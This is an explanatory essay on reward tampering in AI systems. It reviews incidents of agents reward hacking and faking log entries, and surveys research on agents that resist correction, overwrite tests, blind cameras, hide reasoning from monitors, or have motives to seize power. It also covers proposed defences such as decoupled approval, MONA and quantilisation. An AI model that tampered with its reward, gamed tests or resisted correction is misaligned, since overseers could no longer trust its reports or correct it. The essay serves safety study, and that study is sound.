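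*OpenAI’s Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong essay, argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have corrected such serious reward hacking in the less than two months between releases. This is a reason for doubt, but not a strong one. OpenAI says it accelerated its alignment training after the incident and is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for stopping when a task is broken. Those measures could have genuinely reduced the reward hacking, made the model better at recognising this kind of test, or both.

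Other recent findings concern what models notice, which may be a better guide than how they behave when they suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues cite two Anthropic system cards. A monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this sometimes affected its behaviour. Apollo Research has also published a paper titled *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, dated 15 October 2026. Turner's trash-collecting robot needed that kind of foresight to leave its reward button alone, but the same foresight could help a model protect a bad goal from training.

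### Evidence that developers choose

Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from the companies that build them or from people working under conditions those companies set. METR's June evaluation of Sol was subject to a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information.

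OpenAI also set the terms of the July investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. METR dates the official start of that period to 26 June, but nearly everything it reviewed came from the July week. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the research model most responsible, and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training, so nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of rewarded cheating, though that account is plausible and unflattering to the company.

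The two reports also seem to disagree about the records. OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify records, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found faked entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The two statements may refer to different logs, but resolving the discrepancy is central to determining whether the agents really corrupted a measurement.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's technical report for including almost none of the models' own reasoning, though OpenAI's shorter account quotes some. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the same site called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that official accident investigators receive. METR admits that it took care not to discourage companies from inviting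 outsiders in, but it stands by its conclusions. It describes OpenAI as forthcoming, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data.

Government evaluators offer a partial check. AISI ran its own tests, and CAISI, its American counterpart, has built a tool to search its past test transcripts for cheating. But they can observe only how a model behaves in their tests, and a model would have to change its reward during training, on the developer's computers. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, most of which outsiders have never seen described. If a model had overwritten its training reward, the public might not know.

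## Objectives that make tampering pointless

One way to stop an AI from tampering is to keep it away from its measurement module. Africa and Ting conclude that wireheading calls for architectures in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. Blocking access also leaves the agent with a motive to tamper, along with the reasons for self-preservation and deception that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes.

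Everitt and colleagues instead change what the agent maximises, so that it would gain nothing by tampering even if it could. If this works, it should keep working however capable the agent becomes.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

They analyse each design with a causal influence diagram, which represents a decision problem as shapes joined by arrows. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it maximises, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

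*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that chooses posts for a user to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also change the user's opinions, which influence later clicks. The developers want the system to choose posts that suit the user, not to change the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get.

The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on the user's opinions if its influence on them changes how many clicks it can expect, with the other effects of its choice held fixed. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive on a variable $X$ exactly when the arrows form a path

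$$\text{decision}\to\dots\to X\to\dots\to\text{utility}.$$

A system that shows a user posts and is rewarded for clicks can earn more reward by changing the user's opinions. The developers can remove this incentive by instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system may still change the user's opinions, but it gains nothing by doing so. This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user.

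The rule can exclude an incentive, but a path in the diagram shows only that one is possible. The diagram has no numbers to show how strong an incentive is. The rule also doesn't cover side effects, so an agent might still change something by accident while pursuing something else.

A second rule is that if every path from a variable to the utility passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that variable is to learn more from it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives a fitness example in which the agent has a reason to control the user's physical activity directly, but would change the step count or the tracker's firmware only to get better information.

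### Rocks, diamonds and a reward function within reach

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its reward at each step is

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock},t}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, so they intend the diamond parameter to be +1 and the rock parameter to be −1. But the agent starts with a faulty reward function that rewards rocks instead of diamonds. Each parameter has its own tile in the grid, and stepping on the tile switches the parameter between −1 and +1. Another tile represents the user and sets both parameters to their intended values when the agent visits it. The user's tile is next to the agent's starting point, so the agent has to walk around it to avoid correction.

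An agent that maximises observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives a reward of 2 at every step, although the intended reward is 0.

The diagram contains the path $A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$ because the agent's first action can change the reward function $\Theta_2$, which changes the reward $R_2$. The designers want the agent to earn reward only through $A_1\to S_2\to R_2$, where $S_2$ is the state of the world, so they have to remove the first path and keep this one.

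### Judging the future by the present reward function

One solution comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent uses the reward function it has now to score the futures it imagines. At step $k$, the two objectives are

$$\text{standard: }\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{current reward function: }\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

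Changing only the subscript removes the arrows from later reward functions to the rewards the agent is now maximising. The agent also can't alter $\Theta_k$, because it is already in place when the agent acts.

However, the agent may pursue something else once its reward function changes. It might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, receive a correction, and then push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI) and describe two kinds of agent that treat it differently.

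A TI-considering agent predicts that it will follow whatever reward function it has later. This leaves the path $A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$. It is the same as the "realistic" agent of the 2016 self-modification theorem and has the same reason to preserve its reward function. In the grid, it collects rocks, leaves the parameter tiles alone and walks around the user. It does not try to make its reward easier to get, but it does resist correction, which is also reward tampering.

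A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions by its present reward function, even though it won't. This removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$, and with it the last path through the reward function. The agent gains nothing by avoiding the user or stepping on the parameter tiles, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

Its success depends partly on the layout of the grid. The agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction, so if the user's tile were in a distant corner, the agent would probably go on collecting rocks. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, so it might walk across a parameter tile that lay on the shortest route to a rock. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change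 it.

The learning algorithm may also affect which kind of agent developers get. Some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may produce TI-considering agents. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best action next, may produce TI-ignoring ones.

The guarantees for both agents require the reward function to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or AIs could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. Rewards must also depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent has at the time. For the TI-considering agent, the reward function must also contain no information about how the world will change. Otherwise, the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

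### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but cannot plan for them. Another approach is to have the agent learn what the designers intend through a process whose expected result its actions cannot change. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions.

In direct learning, the agent maximises the intended reward, $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. It doesn't know $\Theta_*$ and treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. Feedback can affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions. By the second rule, the agent's only possible reason to influence the feedback is therefore to make it more informative.

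Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. Each object in the goal area earns +1 per step if the user wants it and −1 if not, so the expected reward for pushing either one there is 0. If the agent can learn which one the user wants by visiting the user, it can then earn 1 per step for the rest of the run, so it goes to the user first. It would gain nothing by forging the user's answer, because it would not learn from a forged answer which object the user wants.

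But the agent never observes $\Theta_*$, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to the intended reward, and the designers have to specify this relationship. They might assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but that assumption doesn't hold for feedback that the agent has corrupted. If the specification is wrong, the agent may ignore a genuine correction because it judges it uninformative. It may also seek information by unacceptable means, such as forcibly interrogating the user.

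In the other version, the agent works out which reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that function. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Nothing it actually does can change what would have happened under that policy. The designers don't have to specify how feedback relates to their intentions, because the agent can learn from experience how users update its reward function.

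This agent, too, may ignore genuine corrections. Suppose the cancer AI's harmless policy is to answer the engineers' questions and propose no drugs, but the AI actually introduces a drug that causes repeated remissions. The engineers notice that their counting program rewards relapses, and they correct it. Under the harmless policy nobody would have taken the drug, so the engineers might never have found the fault. If so, the AI would go on maximising the faulty count.

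Both versions can take a lot of computation, but they let the agent plan for several possible reward functions, which may make it more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues also suggest an agent that learns in one of these ways but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If the learning starts to cause problems, the user can replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function.

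| What the agent maximises | What it does in the grid | How it responds to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything | Avoids it if it would lower the reward |
| Present reward function, TI-considering | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists it |
| Present reward function, TI-ignoring | Walks past the user and collects diamonds | Accepts it but doesn't seek it |
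| Intended reward, learned directly | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds | Seeks it, but ignores it if it seems uninformative |
| Reward function under a harmless policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | Ignores it if the harmless policy would not have led to it |

*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes more broadly from this research that an agent treats the people who specify and enforce its goals as part of an environment it can shape. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to stop people from changing its reward function, but it may still have a reason to stop them from switching it off, like Omohundro's chess robot.

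### Scoring beliefs instead of observations

An agent with a protected reward function could still falsify the function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds the agent sees in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. Judging the future by the present reward function doesn't prevent this, because the agent changes only the function's inputs.

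A reward function could depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, such a function can reward the agent only for following that policy. In the grid, it would reward the agent for going up one step, then right, then stopping. But designers who already knew the correct policy could program it directly.

A more practical proposal builds on Hibbard's model-based utility. The reward function receives the agent's belief about the state of the world, $B_t$, instead of its latest observation:

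$$R_t=R(B_t;\Theta).$$

A fake diamond, like the cancer AI's forged scan, then earns no reward, as long as the agent's belief is accurate and the reward function reads it correctly.

The agent might also change the model that produces its beliefs. Suppose the model stores 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1). If a later version stores the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), the old reward function will reward the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent therefore has a reason to preserve its model, and might resist training that would improve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to interfere with it.

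Even then, the agent could exploit any beliefs that the reward function misreads. Its beliefs must also keep track of the task, but a model that learns to predict observations keeps only information that helps with those predictions. In the grid, the real diamond's position is useful for prediction because the fakes all disappear if the agent tries to add a fifth. If the fakes were permanent, the model might not retain that position.

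### Reward as evidence about an unknown goal

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter had already proposed a way for an agent to learn from reward without seeking it. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, and tries to bring about states that score high on this function.

Their example is a chess agent with two possible utility functions. Both give a neutral position a value of 0. Losing is worth −1 under the first, which has a probability of 2/3, and +1 under the second, which has a probability of 1/3. The agent can choose to reach the neutral position or to lose, and it can also tamper with its reward sensor so that it always reports 1.

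Treating reward as evidence is not enough to prevent tampering. If the agent loses with a rigged sensor, it receives a reward of 1. Only the second function gives losing a value of 1, so the agent would conclude that this function was correct and that losing was worth 1. It therefore plans to tamper with the sensor and then lose. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proves that, without a further constraint, the agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

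The constraint compares two predictions. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, including the effects of any tampering. $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that $r$ is the true value of that state, given what the agent believes about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if, in every state that might result,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every }r.$$

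If the agent loses with the sensor fixed at 1, $B$ assigns a probability of 100% to a reward of 1, but $C$ assigns it only 1/3. The constraint forbids this action because the two predictions differ. If the agent loses with an accurate sensor, the predictions agree.

When they agree, the agent can't expect its action to shift its beliefs towards either utility function on average. It may still learn from the reward it actually receives. The value of an action $a$ then simplifies to

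$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent has no incentive to inflate it. Losing is worth $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times1=-\tfrac13$, which is worse than the neutral position.

The designers don't have to list the forbidden kinds of tampering, but they must make $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving $C$ from $B$ in a few situations where the designers are sure that nobody has tampered. They tested this in a toy problem with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, where two such situations were enough. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with accurate sensors.

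The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, but a cancer programme would involve many of both. The agent might still tamper if one of its possible utility functions values the observed reward itself. That function fits every reward the agent could receive, so the agent can't rule it out from experience. As with Cohen's camera hypothesis, the protection may depend on how unlikely the agent thought that function was at the start.

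### Testing the idea in learning systems

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging changes by present values into a training method. When the agent receives a reward that differs noticeably from its prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies' behaviour using the agent's present estimates of reward. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

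In one version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. A copy of the agent that learns about the switch starts pushing rocks. The agent still rates rocks as bad by its current estimates, so it rejects what the copy learned.

Researchers tested the method on seven simulated tasks in which ordinary learners exploited faults in the reward. Agents using the method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the agents using the method first needed experience that contained no hacking, which the researchers provided in the grid tasks by removing the opportunity to hack. In one task, a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato, and the method worked there only when the researchers supplied a model that kept track of the real tomatoes.

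A simpler method did nearly as well. It learned to predict reward from the clean experience, froze those predictions and trained on them without comparing copies. It performed as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so the clean experience may provide much of the protection.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimate of a policy's performance is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the method will reject any experience that would reduce true performance by more than $2\epsilon$. But small errors can add up. With the discount factor of 0.95 and the 30-step forecasts they used in the grids, an error of 0.1 in each predicted reward could in the worst case hide a total loss of about 3.1.

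The method would probably reject some genuine corrections too. If the agent's first estimates favoured rocks and the user then began to reward diamonds, learning from the user would lower the agent's score as measured by those first estimates. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that poor initial estimates can entrench bad preferences.

*MONA* (2025) uses the path rule to analyse short-sighted training. An ordinary agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent can have an incentive to control only the state and rewards that its present action leads to directly. This removes the incentive for multi-step plans to reach the counter, but the agent could still have an incentive to tamper in a single step.

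### What the cancer AI would do

A cancer AI that judges the future by its present counting program has no reason to set the count to the maximum or to seek more memory to store a higher number. But it might preserve that program and falsify every record the program reads. Basing the reward on the AI's beliefs about the patients removes the incentive to falsify the records. If the AI is also TI-ignoring, it has no reason to stop the engineers from correcting the program. Everitt and colleagues propose this combination and conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, tampering is not an instrumental goal for the resulting agent.

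The combination doesn't fix a bad measure, such as a program that counts repeated remissions. Its guarantee also depends on the diagram being correct. *Agent Incentives* points out that designers have to know the causal relationships, and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. Suppose the hospital publishes the counting program, and donors give more when it reports more cures. The program is then no longer private, and the AI could rewrite it to attract donations and use the money to cure more patients. This would raise its reward even as measured by the old program.

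Training must also produce a system that pursues the stated objective. Everitt and colleagues analyse the objective that designers set, not what a trained model may come to pursue instead. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly distinguishes between a control incentive, which concerns what the best policies would gain from, and an agent's intention, which concerns why it chose its policy. Turner's argument therefore applies to safer objectives too, and training on one may not reliably produce a system that wants what it describes.

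Finally, the AI's beliefs have to be accurate, especially about the results of unusual plans. A planner chooses whatever it predicts will score best, so it tends to find plans that its model overrates. In one of Opryshko and colleagues' runs with the simpler method, for example, a simulated walking robot trained on frozen reward predictions. It found behaviour that the model predicted would earn far more reward than was possible, and its true performance collapsed.

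## Training methods that protect the measurement

Designers can also let an AI keep maximising the reward it receives, but change how it gets that reward, how far ahead it plans or what it can access. These changes fit into existing training more easily than a new objective does, but each one blocks only some kinds of tampering.

### Why one source of reward is not enough

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that an agent can't learn what its designers want if everything it knows about the goal comes through a channel that might be corrupt in any way. In the paper's model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there. In one example, a household robot stands in the shower and short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum.

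The robot has no more reason to suspect the shower reading than to suspect the reward for baking cakes. The proof formalizes this symmetry by pairing every possible world with a mirror image, in which a state worth $r$ is really worth $1-r$ and a different corruption function produces the same observations. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a true total of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it earns $t-G$ in the mirror world.

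Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the first world. The highest possible total in the mirror world is then $t-m$. The agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best policy, is

$$M-G\ \text{ in the first world and }\ (t-m)-(t-G)=G-m\ \text{ in the mirror.}$$

The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$ or more. If policies can earn between 10 and 90 over 100 steps, every agent, however capable, has a regret of at least 40 in one of the two worlds.

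Real corruption is rarely so unrestricted, so Everitt and colleagues also consider easier worlds, where only a few states are corrupt and high rewards are common. An agent that maximises observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible. So can an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. It explores every state and settles on the one that seems best, but it cannot check whether that state is corrupt. The value-learning agent that Everitt and Hutter had proposed a year earlier relied on its designers to identify some situations in which its sensor was accurate.

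It helps if the agent can learn about a state while in a different one. The robot could go to the kitchen and ask a person whether it should spend its time in the shower. If the agent receives false information in at most $q$ states, it can learn a state's true reward by asking about it from one state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. If $q$ is 3, reports from seven states are enough, because at least four of them must be correct and will agree.

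Some training methods provide this kind of cross-checking. A person can occasionally evaluate a situation carefully while the agent is back in the laboratory, and stories can describe almost any situation, wherever the agent is. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the person's choices mainly reveal the value of states close to the current one. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining several sources.

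But their proof assumes that the agent can't change the corruption, and they leave open what happens when it can, as Alexander's AI can. Five independent registers would protect the cancer count if two were faulty, but an AI that could forge three could still falsify the count.

### Choosing at random among good options

If no second source is available, the agent can optimise less hard. A quantilising agent, proposed by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, picks at random from all the options whose observed reward is above some threshold. If few of those options are corrupt, it will probably pick one that isn't.

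With a suitable threshold, its average regret per step is at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/N}\right)^2,$$

where $q$ of the $N$ states are corrupt. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, this is about 0.06, whereas a reward maximiser's regret can be close to 1. The bound requires that the agent can stay in any state it chooses and that states with a high true reward are common.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and each goal tile was worth 0.9. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table gives the average true reward per step for a standard Q-learning agent and for quantilising agents with three thresholds.

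| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

With four goal tiles, a random choice among the five high-reward tiles lands on a goal tile four times out of five, which should give an average true reward of about 0.72. Results vary widely around the averages because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there. With one goal tile, an even choice between it and the corrupt tile should give 0.45, and all three quantilising agents did worse.

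Choosing the threshold would be the main difficulty for the cancer AI. Suppose 999 drug programmes and one plan to rewrite the counter would each show at least a million cures a month. With the threshold at a million, the AI has a one-in-1,000 chance of choosing to tamper. If the threshold is instead 90% of the largest number the counter can hold, rewriting the counter is the only plan that qualifies. So the designers have to know roughly how many cures the drug programmes can achieve. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that high true rewards are common. The general version of the agent also has to estimate the value of every fixed policy, which makes it impractical outside toy problems.

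### A reward made of movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world for studying tampering by neural-network agents. In most simulators, the agent can't touch the channel that delivers its reward. In this one, the distance between two blocks on the floor represents the reward, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies every reading from then on.

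The blocks stand for any feedback that an AI can influence. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. It might encourage the user to depend on addictive games, because the user would then be easier to predict and satisfy. The simulator also keeps a true score that the agent never sees, so researchers can measure tampering as the gap between the feedback the supervisor sent and the feedback the agent received.

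### Asking about a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses REALab to test a different way of giving an agent feedback. A supervisor scores how good an action would be, including its later consequences, so the agent can aim for the highest immediate score. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training adjusts only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

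Suppose the cancer AI is equally likely to run a trial, which the supervisor scores 1, or to tamper with the counter, which the supervisor scores 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next score the AI receives.

| Action taken | Action asked about | Supervisor's score | Score received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Trial | 1 | 1 |
| Trial | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Trial | 1 | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 10 |

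An ordinary learner always receives feedback on the action it took, so only the first and last rows can occur. Tampering brings 10 and a trial brings 1, so training strengthens tampering. With decoupled approval, all four rows are equally likely. Questions about trials bring 6 on average and questions about tampering bring 5, so training strengthens trials. The difference of 1 is the same as it would be without tampering.

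Uesato and colleagues' proof of the general result assumes that tampering adds the same amount whatever the agent asked about, a condition they consider too strong for many real settings. That condition doesn't hold for Alexander's AI, which overwrites the number instead of adding to it. If tampering set the next score to exactly 10, the averages in the example would be 5.5 for trials and 5 for tampering, so training would still favour trials, but more weakly. If the score then stayed at 10 forever, every answer would be the same and the AI would learn nothing more. Decoupling also fails if tampering raises the score only for questions about tampering, for example because the AI has persuaded its supervisor that rewriting the counter is a good idea.

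In the main test, the agent collected small apples worth 1 each and then unlocked a door to a large apple worth 10. The table shows how often the reading was badly wrong at some point in an episode, and the average true score.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
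| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on a reward it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is probably about how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The best decoupled agent matched that rate.

Approval without decoupling had already removed most of the tampering. Those agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't seek the blocks out. However, their supervisor was unusually good because it was a neural network that had learned the task from the true reward and could judge the long-term value of every action. A human supervisor would make mistakes, and would have to evaluate many actions that nobody carried out. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more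 than people could supervise one by one.

### A sealed room

Short-sightedness could also limit what an AI does after it has learned how its reward reaches it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that has no reason to seek power in the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room, where it prints text on a screen and a human operator types replies and rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining steps earn 0. The agent maximises only its reward for the current episode, which is final before anything it has done can affect the world outside.

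Cohen later argued that an advanced agent would compete with humanity for the energy to defend its reward. The sealed room is meant to remove that motive. Even if the agent in the room knew how to take over the world, a takeover would come too late to raise the reward it cares about.

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this reasoning. The agent has to learn how its reward works, and it might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory finally holds. As in Cohen's example of the box and the camera, this hypothesis fits the data as well as the intended one as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that reached this conclusion could try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change that number.

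Their solution is to make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model's initial weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the amount of working memory it may use while the door is shut and $\beta$ is a number below 1. Between episodes, it may use unlimited memory. A dangerous model, in which outside events affect the current reward, has to simulate the outside world while the door is shut, whereas a harmless model can leave that work until the door opens. If $\beta$ is one half and the dangerous model needs 20 more memory cells, it starts with about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have had.

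If every sufficiently accurate dangerous model needs more memory than the true one, the designers can choose a small enough $\beta$ to make it as likely as they wish that the agent will eventually use only harmless models. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. The evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't show that it holds for every dangerous model.

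Exploration could be dangerous too, so a human mentor chooses every action in exploratory episodes. These episodes become rarer over time, and Cohen and his co-authors prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Like AIXI, the agent can't be built because it needs far too much computation. The researchers hope that engineers could keep the room and the short episodes in a practical system.

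They expect such an agent to propose groundbreaking cancer research if its operator gives it enough data. But the operator has to reward the proposal before anyone outside can test the drug. The agent therefore gains by being convincing, and being correct helps only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They suggest learning from failures. If a proposal turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can return and ask the agent for the strongest argument against its next one. This could work for errors that people discover in time, but it would be harder with a drug that looked good for ten years before causing harm.

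### One step at a time

Google DeepMind's *MONA* applies short-sighted training to systems that developers can already build. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system chooses each action to maximise

$$r^I+r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer supplies the foresight, so the system has no incentive to follow a long plan unless each step looks useful to the overseer.

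Suppose the cancer AI needs one month to get access to its counter and could then set its reward to 1 every month. The overseer sees little use in that access and gives the step a reward of 0.2, while a month of drug trials earns 0.6. An ordinary learner that looks four months ahead expects a total of 3.2 from tampering and 2.4 from running trials, so it seeks access. A MONA agent compares only the rewards for the next step, 0.2 and 0.6, so it runs the trial. But if somebody gives it access by mistake, it can rewrite the counter in a single step worth 1, and so has a reason to do it.

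In the first of the researchers' three test settings, a small Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the model never saw. The model trained with MONA received the same feedback and had a lower measured reward, but it wrote better code. Both results come from ten runs.

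In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the forms, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model did about as well as possible without nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

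A mistake in one experiment weakens this apparent evidence that training against a monitor teaches a model to hide what it is doing. The researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before training began.

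The third setting is the closest to reward tampering. An agent in a grid with two boxes earns 1 for each one it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one of the boxes, it can push in both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, and the one-step agent did not. However, the one-step agent needed accurate judgements from its overseer. When the researchers added errors to those judgements, the agent became less reliable at the task, and agents that looked a few steps ahead did better without blocking the camera.

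*MONA*'s protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan setting, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. Nationality then influenced the decisions again, because the model could earn approval by writing a summary that steered the copy. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan seems good without using the plan's actual outcome. Expert forecasters might judge better, but they could also predict a high reward for a plan that exploits a flaw, and the overseer would then approve it.

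For the cancer AI, this means giving up some of the most useful evidence, because the approval for starting a trial could not depend on whether the patients later recovered. The AI would also be unlikely to learn a treatment strategy that no expert could follow. *MONA* compares such a strategy to a famous move by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

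Google DeepMind therefore doesn't recommend MONA for current systems and advises developers to monitor them more closely instead. It considers MONA useful when developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. The tests with language models had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for days. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from the training it is applied to. A model that had already learned to pursue a high score could still do so over many steps.

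### Protecting the graders of language models

For language models, the simplest safeguard is to keep the grader where the model can't change it. The model in *From Rebound to Remedy* rewrote its tests. Locking the tests prevents this if the lock holds, but a model can still write code that passes them without solving the problem. *MONA* lists this as a single-step hack that its own method can't stop.

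Africa and Ting found in an experiment that models inflated their own grades less when the grades didn't affect their reward. They caution that separating grades from reward may not be enough for models that understand their situation. Such a model might guess that people will use its grades to train its successor or to decide whether to deploy it. It would then have a reason to inflate its grades even though they didn't affect its present reward.

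Hidden checks can show that a measure no longer tracks the task. In the programming experiment, ordinary training earned the higher measured reward but did worse on the unseen tests. Such tests have to stay hidden, but METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had obtained information about secret tests. Developers also weaken a hidden check if they use its results as the reward, because training then favours whatever satisfies the check.

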